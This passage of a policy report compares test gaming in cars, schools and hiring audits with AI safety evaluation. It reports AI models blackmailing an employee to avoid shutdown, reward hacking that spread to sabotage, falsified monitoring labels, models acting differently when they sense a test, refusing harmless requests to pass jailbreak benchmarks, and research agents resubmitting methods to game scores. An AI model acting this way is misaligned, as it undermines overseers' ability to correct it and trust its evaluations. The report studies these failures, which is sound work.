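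Most cases are harder to judge. Suppose a laboratory runs its test at 23°C, and a car's software weakens the pollution controls below 10°C. The manufacturer may be protecting the engine from damage, saving fuel, or exploiting the lack of a cold-weather test, but the car pollutes just as much in winter whatever the reason.

In 2026, the English High Court considered strategies of this kind in the *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*. About 1.6 million people had sued manufacturers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault-Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën over diesel cars. Both sides agreed that the cars didn't have to meet the test's emission limits outside the test. The court decided that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and must have the purpose of making the pollution controls work better when it senses that feature. It wasn't enough for the claimants to show that the controls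 worked less well on the road.

Under that definition, the court upheld only two of the 38 allegations, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*. One concerned a device that manipulated coolant temperature in Mercedes cars. The company had already removed the device with a software update in December 2015. The other concerned the way some older Peugeot and Citroën engines injected fuel.

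Other courts may define a defeat device differently. According to Clifford Chance's *“Dieselgate” Group Litigation* (2026), the English judge declined to follow an influential ruling by the EU's top court, partly because she thought it rested on a factual error. The High Court said that under a broader definition it would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, although most of the allegations would still have failed. In October the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, but they can still ask the Court of Appeal for it directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

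A manufacturer can also change the test results instead of the engine. In a consent decree with the truck maker Hino, the EPA (2026) alleges that the company regularly altered its emission test data for over a decade, affecting about 105,000 highway truck engines. A better test wouldn't have prevented this, because Hino supplied the numbers.

### Carbon dioxide on paper and on the road

In 2009, the European Union adopted limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. Each manufacturer must meet a target for the average emissions of the cars it sells, as measured in a laboratory. It can do this by improving its engines, selling more small cars, or getting better laboratory results without changing the cars much.

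*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) examines how carmakers responded to an emissions policy, using data on the European car market from 1998 to 2011. Official emission ratings fell by 14% because carmakers adopted new technology and gamed the test, rather than selling smaller cars or changing which models they sold. Reynaert concludes that the policy missed its emission target and left society no better off.

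The growing gap between official and on-road emissions shows how much of an improvement can exist only on paper. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more. With a gap of 4%, a car with an official rating of 200 grams per kilometre really emits 208. With a gap of 37%, a car that emits the same 208 grams has an official rating of only 152. Official ratings could therefore have fallen by 24% over those years without any improvement on the road. (Gaming needn't explain the whole gap, since traffic and driving habits may also have changed.)

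Reynaert explains that better testing would have forced manufacturers to adopt more expensive technology and raise prices. It would also have cut emissions by much more, enough to make the policy worthwhile overall. Because prices would have risen, drivers had little reason to press for a stricter test, even though manufacturers' gaming of the existing one meant that buyers' cars used more fuel than advertised.

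In 2017, the EU began replacing the laboratory test with one much closer to real driving. Drivers' reports to a German website had shown the 37% gap under the old test. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, they showed a gap of about 11–12%. New cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. Using readings from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found a larger gap of 18% for combustion cars and ordinary hybrids registered in 2021, and 19% for those registered in 2023. The 2023 readings cover only 13% of that year's new cars of these types, so the small rise may not be real. But ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier study of about 162,600 cars from the website, also found the gap growing again after the reform.

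Plug-in hybrids are much worse. They run on a battery or a combustion engine, so their official rating depends on what share of the distance regulators assume people drive on the battery. A car that emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery is rated at 24 grams if the rule assumes 85% battery driving. The same car emits 80 grams if its owner uses the battery for only half the distance, and 160 if the owner never plugs it in.

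Owners use the battery far less than the rule assumed. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted nearly four times their official rating, and those registered in 2023 about five times. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) reports more recent EU data on 220,000 cars, which show 145 grams on the road against an official 24. Manufacturers don't control whether people plug their cars in, so the gap doesn't come from a defeat device, or even from tuning in the usual sense. But when they sell plug-in hybrids, the rule rewards them as if people drove the cars mostly on electricity.

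Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new European cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimated on-road figure by only 1%. Nearly all the on-road improvement therefore came from electric cars, which were the robust method in this market because they have no exhaust however people drive them.

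Regulators can use the meters to correct the official figures, but doing so has become politically contentious. The EU adjusted its assumption about battery driving in 2025 and plans to do so again in 2027. According to newmobility.news (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections. T&E, a campaign group for cleaner transport, says in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that the car lobby wants the EU to scrap these corrections. The law also requires the European Commission to assess whether it could use the meters to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030. According to the Commission, national authorities must also check official ratings by testing cars already in use.

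### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s Texas tested its pupils every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, and the results could bring schools rewards or penalties. Scores rose very quickly. Some Texas pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no such consequences.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas pupils' gains on the state test with their gains on the national test. In fourth-grade maths, Texas pupils improved significantly more on the national test than pupils in the country as a whole, so they did learn something, but they improved less than on the state test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a review of the dispute that followed, describes the researchers' overall finding as small gains on the national test, similar to those nationwide, and "soaring" scores on the state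 test.

The review's title refers to another team at the research organisation RAND that had praised Texas for its results on the national test. The two teams disagreed about how well Texas had done compared with other states. Even if the more favourable team was right, its finding doesn't explain why scores rose so much faster on the state test than on the national one.

One way to measure this is to divide the gain on the independent test by the gain on the test that has consequences. If pupils improve by 0.4 standard deviations on the state test and 0.1 on the national one (invented figures), a quarter of the gain carries over. The rest may still be real. Texas may have taught skills that its own test covered and the national one didn't, and pupils may have made less effort on a test that didn't affect them. But low effort would lower the national scores every year, so it would hide an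 improvement only if effort fell over time.

Teachers can raise scores by teaching the subject well, by drilling pupils on familiar kinds of question, or by cheating. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) mentions that prosecutors charged about a dozen Atlanta educators over cheating on school tests. Drilling is in one respect more worrying than cheating, because it is legal and any school can do it. It is also the kind of shift in effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

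### How closely AI resembles these cases

AI customers, like truck buyers, sometimes prefer the less safe product. Truck buyers bought engines that polluted on the motorway because they used less fuel, and Anthropic has promoted its models partly by promising that safeguards will interrupt people less often. A developer that runs its own tests and reports its own scores, as Chinese companies do for their in-house assessments, also has some of the opportunities Hino had to falsify results. In contrast, IIHS runs its crash tests itself instead of leaving them to carmakers.

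Tuning will probably be even harder to distinguish from cheating in AI. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but test-specific training can leave an AI model behaving better in test-like conversations than elsewhere without anybody intending it. Under the English court's definition, that would look more like lawful tuning than a defeat device. An AI law that copied the ban on defeat devices would cover a model deliberately built to behave differently when tested, but could easily miss the more ordinary case where nobody intended the difference.

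Regulators could also see roughly what the car tests had left out. After testing one front corner of a car, for example, IIHS could add a test of the other. Nobody can list what a chatbot's tests leave out in the same way, because people use chatbots in many languages and for purposes their developers never considered.

A fix that covers only the tested cases is likely to protect people less well in AI than it did in cars. A weak passenger side matters only as often as cars happen to hit something on that side, but people who attack chatbots search for gaps and can tell others what they find.

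AI test scores will also be harder to check against results in the world. IIHS could count deaths, and European regulators can read fuel meters in millions of cars. An AI company could count common failures such as over-refusal in its own records, but a disaster involving a biological weapon is so rare that years without one would be little evidence of whether a model had become safer.

Schools are the closest match to AI developers in how improvements carry over. A pupil who learns fractions properly can use them on any test, whereas strengthening the left side of a car does nothing for the right side. AI training can also carry over, as it did when Anthropic trained models on ethical advice instead of test-like scenarios.

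## How AI developers behave when a score counts

None of the researchers whose work is described below directly observed a developer choosing between a cheap safety method and a more robust one under a binding numeric rule. To see that choice, they would need internal company records showing which methods the company rejected and what it expected them to cost. The closest evidence concerns China's test-preparation agencies and Anthropic's disclosure that it trained two released models on scenarios resembling a safety test. Most of the other evidence comes from fairness tests for hiring and lending software, a public ranking of chatbots, and companies' responses to outside safety evaluations.

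A company's motives are also hard to infer from its score. The score goes up whether a developer trains on test questions in order to pass, collects them by accident with the rest of its web data, or uses the test to find a real weakness and fix it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

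### Hiring software and the four-fifths rule

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US guideline for fairness in hiring, federal agencies generally treat it as a warning sign if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and hiring software advances 100 of the men and 78 of the women. The rates are 50% and 39%, so the ratio is 0.78. The employer could reach 0.8 by advancing two more women. It could also reach it by rejecting three more men, which wouldn't help any of the women.

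This is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. But a low ratio can attract an investigation, which gives employers and developers a strong incentive to aim for the threshold, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024). That incentive may have weakened. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

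Much of the public data on these ratios comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the selection ratios by sex and race. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so any pressure to reach 0.8 comes from the risk of a lawsuit or a federal investigation.

Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in 13 audit reports, and only nine were below 0.8. This may be because employers chose not to post poor results, rather than because developers adjusted their software to clear the threshold. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it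 may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

Selective publication probably explains much of the pattern, so these ratios are weak evidence that developers tuned their models. A cluster of results just above 0.8, with very few just below, would be stronger evidence.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the smaller collection less than it seems to, because one audit can report many ratios. An audit with 30 ratios, each with a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, has about an even chance of containing at least one that does. Still, many employers and vendors evidently published unfavourable results.

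The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45% of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants gave no information and all belonged to the first group, that group's selection rate could be between 30% and 63%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be between 0.6 and about 1.27.

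Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits didn't use real applicants. The law lets employers with too little data of their own use "test data", and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some of these, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores are similar on average for every group, so such an audit would probably give the employer a favourable report however the tool treated real people. An auditor might do this out of laziness or confusion rather than to hide anything.

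### Deciding not to be covered

A company can avoid the cost of complying by staying outside the rule. Local Law 144 makes this fairly easy, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

Suppose an employer bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers the test to 20%, the law may no longer cover the software, even though its score still counts for 40%.

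In Wright and colleagues' study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it complied by not using such tools to hire for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere.

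These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use automated tools, might have decided that its tools aren't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell the lawful cases from the unlawful ones.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case that relies on a published audit could cost much more. Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may therefore consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish evidence for a federal case.

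The New York State Comptroller later reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

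Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some other New York employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This may or may not have helped applicants, since the people who replaced the software could be biased too and don't have to be audited.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that employers used their discretion, but much weaker evidence of how many did so just to escape the audit. Their behaviour could also change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes much more aggressive enforcement by the responsible city agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

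Most of these companies buy hiring software rather than develop it, so their behavior is only a partial guide to that of AI developers. But a developer that judges whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold has similar discretion, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests a similar temptation.

### How a model can look fair only on the test

*D-hacking*, short for discrimination-hacking, means choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular set of data when it won't be as fair in use. The name comes from *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a statistically significant result. A company can do this deliberately, but an engineer can also do it in good faith by comparing several models and picking the one with the best score.

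Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, demonstrated the problem with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four common types of model with software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. They repeated this ten times, each time dividing the data at random into one part for training and another for testing. One type, logistic regression, had by far the largest average gap, but on one of the ten divisions it looked the fairest of the four:

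| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on logistic regression's best division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

A company that reported only that division could present the worst model as the best. If a rule set a maximum gap of 8%, only logistic regression would pass. The reported score would not show the problem, and the model's accuracy was about the same as usual.

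Fairness results are especially prone to random variation because they compare groups, each smaller than the whole sample. Suppose the test data contain 100 men and 100 women, and the model approves about half of each. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for the overall approval rate, but about 7 points for the gap between men and women. Retraining the model on different data also changes it a little, which adds more variation.

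A second problem arises when the people in the test differ from the people who later use the system. Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the area. Logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%, and the decision tree's from 6.8% to 12.1%. All four models would have met a 10% limit in Suffolk County, but only two would have in the more rural part. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County (1.0%), but in the more rural part its gap was 5.9%, larger than the support vector machine's 2.7%.

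These experiments are good evidence that a company could choose an unfair model and still pass, but they don't show how often companies do, because the researchers trained the models themselves. Ordinary engineering would be enough to cause the effect. An engineer who tested each model on several splits of the data would probably notice the first problem. Noticing the second requires data from the places where the company will use the model, and that data may be expensive or not yet exist.

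Black, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory models before they use one. Such a search can find real improvements with little loss of accuracy. But it conflicts with the aim of testing models reliably, because the more models a company compares on the same data, the more likely it is that the best one scored well partly by chance.

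A company can also keep the model and change the measurement. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes reporting only the fairness measures that a model passes, or changing which personal characteristics to analyze. For example, a lender could announce that it approves men and women at equal rates without mentioning that, among applicants who would have repaid, it rejects women far more often than men. This is harder to do by accident than D-hacking, because somebody has seen the bad results and left them out. The paper demonstrates the practice on existing datasets but doesn't show that any particular company has done it.

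### Private testing before a public ranking

Chatbot Arena provides better evidence of what large AI developers do. No law requires a model to do well in this public ranking, but a high position brings publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It also used battles collected from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under anonymous names. Meta had 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. The paper found none from academic laboratories, which apparently didn't know they could test models privately.

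They then submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places in both cases, and in the first case the model was no better at all. (The 50-point gain in the paper's simulation is a less reliable guide to size, because the paper elsewhere gives about 100 points from testing only ten variants.)

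The more variants a developer tests, the more luck inflates the best score. The published error margins imply a standard error of about 10 points for each of Meta's 27 variants. If the variants had all been equally good, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. They presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real.

Training on the Arena's own questions helps even more. The researchers trained three versions of a small model on the same number of examples but took different shares of them from Chatbot Arena. They tested the results on 500 Arena questions, with another AI model as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

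| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins against a rival model on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed about the same or fell slightly. MMLU is a very different kind of test, so this doesn't rule out improvements in other conversations. But it shows how much a developer can gain on one test without a general improvement. Old questions also help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

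A developer often finishes with several candidates that are good at different things. Users' votes in the Arena are a reasonable way to choose between them, so using them for this isn't necessarily gaming. The researchers accept that private testing has valid uses. They mainly object that companies could hide the losing scores and that only some companies had the opportunity. Meta tested heavily, with 27 variants, but that doesn't show whether it wanted to learn what users liked or to get the highest score, and it could easily have wanted both.

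Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the same ranking, so they had an interest in the result. Their count of private variants is still fairly direct evidence of how developers behave, which the D-hacking experiments don't provide. The main weakness for this report is that Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety. It also rewards every extra point, while a pass mark gives no reward for scoring above it.

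### What companies do with outside findings

Outside evaluators often find safety problems that no rule requires a company to fix. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happened after such findings. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They classed 211 as possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company, based on what developers treat as hazardous in their own safety frameworks, and 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk.

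For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

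The 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored. A company might fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or remove it in the next model without mentioning the evaluator. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace. Each of these cases would count as no response, even though the company had made an ordinary engineering or security decision.

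Even so, the result fits the idea that companies give less attention to problems outside the measures they have to meet. To test this, researchers would need to compare these findings with similar ones that did affect a required score. If companies fixed most of the findings that affected a score but few of the others, that would be strong evidence that the score made the difference. Without this comparison, slowness or secrecy could also explain the figures.

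### Who pays the evaluators

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and hires its auditor. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the company or in the audit's outcome, but it presumably wants to be hired again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when information on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Employers may have chosen not to publish failed audits, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient. Air pollution regulators have relied on outside auditors for longer, and Wright and colleagues cite research that found false or fabricated data from both these auditors and the companies.

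Similar concerns apply to the most capable AI models. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access to unreleased models has a reason to accept a narrow set of questions or word its conclusions gently. It could do this without falsifying anything, for example by testing only the subjects the company suggests.

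Evaluators with other sources of funding have different incentives. The insurers that fund IIHS's crash tests pay out less when cars protect people better, so they benefit from a demanding test. A government institute doesn't need to win a developer's business, but it may still need the developer's cooperation. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, so that a company can't satisfy all of them in the same way. That would also make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient evaluator, provided someone else chooses the evaluators.

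## Whether a passing score carries over to untested situations

A safety score measures a model's behaviour on questions like those in the test, which may be a small part of what people use the model for. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's conversations resemble the test, and two models each behave safely in 99% of them. In the remaining conversations, one behaves safely 97% of the time and the other 85%. The two models have the same score, but across all conversations one behaves unsafely 2.6% of the time and the other 12.2%.

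Models can differ like this because many habits produce the same answers to a fixed set of questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on six requests. The three dangerous ones all happen to contain the word "help", and the three safe ones don't. A model that recognises danger and a model that refuses anything containing "help" both get perfect scores, but only the first refuses when a child asks for bomb-making instructions without saying "help".

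Further training can also expose a hidden difference, as it did with the suppressed knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models.

### Anthropic's attempts to stop blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Related tests gave a model the chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

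Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 to compare ways of fixing this. The model's initial training ended before Anthropic publicly described the tests, so that training couldn't have included those descriptions.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios built like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved acceptably. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, which surprised them because every transcript showed an AI turning down an opportunity much like those in the tests.

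They then changed the replies and kept the same kind of scenario. They gave the model an extra instruction before it generated each reply, for example to act openly and within established rules, and removed that instruction before training. In the new replies, the model still turned down the unethical option but explained why at greater length. Training on the best of these sets cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

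Finally, they tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without a person's approval. Claude declines to pick a number, says operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The AI only gives advice in these conversations, whereas in the blackmail tests it acts on its own and uses tools.

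| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, acceptable replies | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, replies that give reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

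The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the differences.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping a similar rewriting of the users' questions made almost no difference, and the rate was 2%.

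Good results on three tests could still reflect a narrow improvement, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure. Training a model to behave well in test-like scenarios lowered the blackmail scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on these separate measures.

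The more robust method also used fewer tokens, 3 million against 85 million. Even a developer that cares only about minimizing token use would choose it, unlike in the earlier three-method example.

Token counts leave out the work of writing the examples and searching for a method that works, so the total effort saved is harder to judge. Anthropic tried many sets of examples, starting with test-specific training because that was the obvious thing to do. A developer facing a pass mark of 95% could have stopped once training on replies with reasons had reduced misbehaviour to 3%, without finding out that training on advice took fewer tokens and worked better. Anthropic kept looking because it considered blackmail a symptom of a much broader problem.

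Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received test-specific training of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, so it would have met nearly any pass mark based on that test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which had the newer training. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored low partly because it recognised that it was being tested, a problem described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

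By training on the test, Anthropic also lost a warning sign. A high blackmail rate had previously suggested that the model's safety training had gaps, but a near-zero rate after test-specific training was much weaker evidence that the gaps had closed.

Robust training sometimes takes much more text. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. One collection of over 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. That was about 100 times as much text as the advice, and it left a higher failure rate, though the starting rate was also higher. The material wasn't aimed at blackmail, so the improvement carried over. In a small Claude model, it also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

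### Chat training and agent tasks

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original blackmail problem mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. That had been enough when people mostly used models for chatting, but not for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor. The researchers suspect that in an unfamiliar set-up the model fell back on patterns from its initial training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

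Even a fairly superficial change to the format of the training chats helped. The researchers took ordinary chats containing harmful requests and added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions, without changing the user's words. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved somewhat faster during training than it did with plain chats.

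MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap between chat tests and agent tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). *Reward hacking* means earning a high training score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tricking the program that checks the model's code. A model that learned to do this in Anthropic's coding exercises also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Chat-style safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better.

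A regulator that tested such a model only in chats could easily have passed it. China's 90% test mostly works this way, since graders judge replies to individual questions. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave if a company let it send emails or edit code.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measured result, but Lindsey's team investigates what goes wrong in Anthropic's models, and Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

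In July 2026, Anthropic also published four new case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. A developer that had trained its model not to blackmail people would have had little reason to expect all of these behaviors.

Lindsey's view is compatible with the blackmail experiment. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, so typical training could still carry over badly.

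### Optimising for several tests at once

Training aimed at a test can also work well outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try one training method after another and build on whatever raised the score, roughly as a developer under pressure to pass might. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and a small open model for each. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

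The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is about 32%. If it fails to improve on even one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

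For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and probes another over several turns.

This is good evidence that a passing score carries over, but only to similar situations. The researchers deliberately chose withheld benchmarks in which the failure has the same cause. For example, they paired tests of lying under pressure with another test of lying under pressure, not with one in which somebody instructs the model to lie. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld benchmark was an unused part of a benchmark the agents were already working on.

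The rules were also stricter than those a developer faces under China's standard. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data.

The number of benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one to work on, the gains stayed there. (A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page. For the three jailbreak benchmarks, the table gives the result of the median agent's best method on the benchmark it worked on.)

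| The only benchmark the agents worked on | Gap closed on it | What happened on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | Gap closed by −11.9% on one and 2.0% on another |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 69.3% | Average change within 3 points of zero |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 24.2% | Average change within 3 points of zero |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 79.2% | Average change within 3 points of zero |

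By the measure used earlier for Texas schools, roughly none of the gain carried over.

A model can score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that passed it. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The researchers detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The rules forbade retesting and test-specific training, but in 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts, but a developer that marks its own test has no outside monitor to catch such cheating.

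Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

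That result is weaker evidence of carry-over than the experiments on small models. Sonnet 5 picked the winner with the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%, so the figure doesn't show how the model would do on a different test. The efficiency comparison is also generous, because the audit measured only ten kinds of failure, while Anthropic's usual training also has to deal with others, such as political bias.

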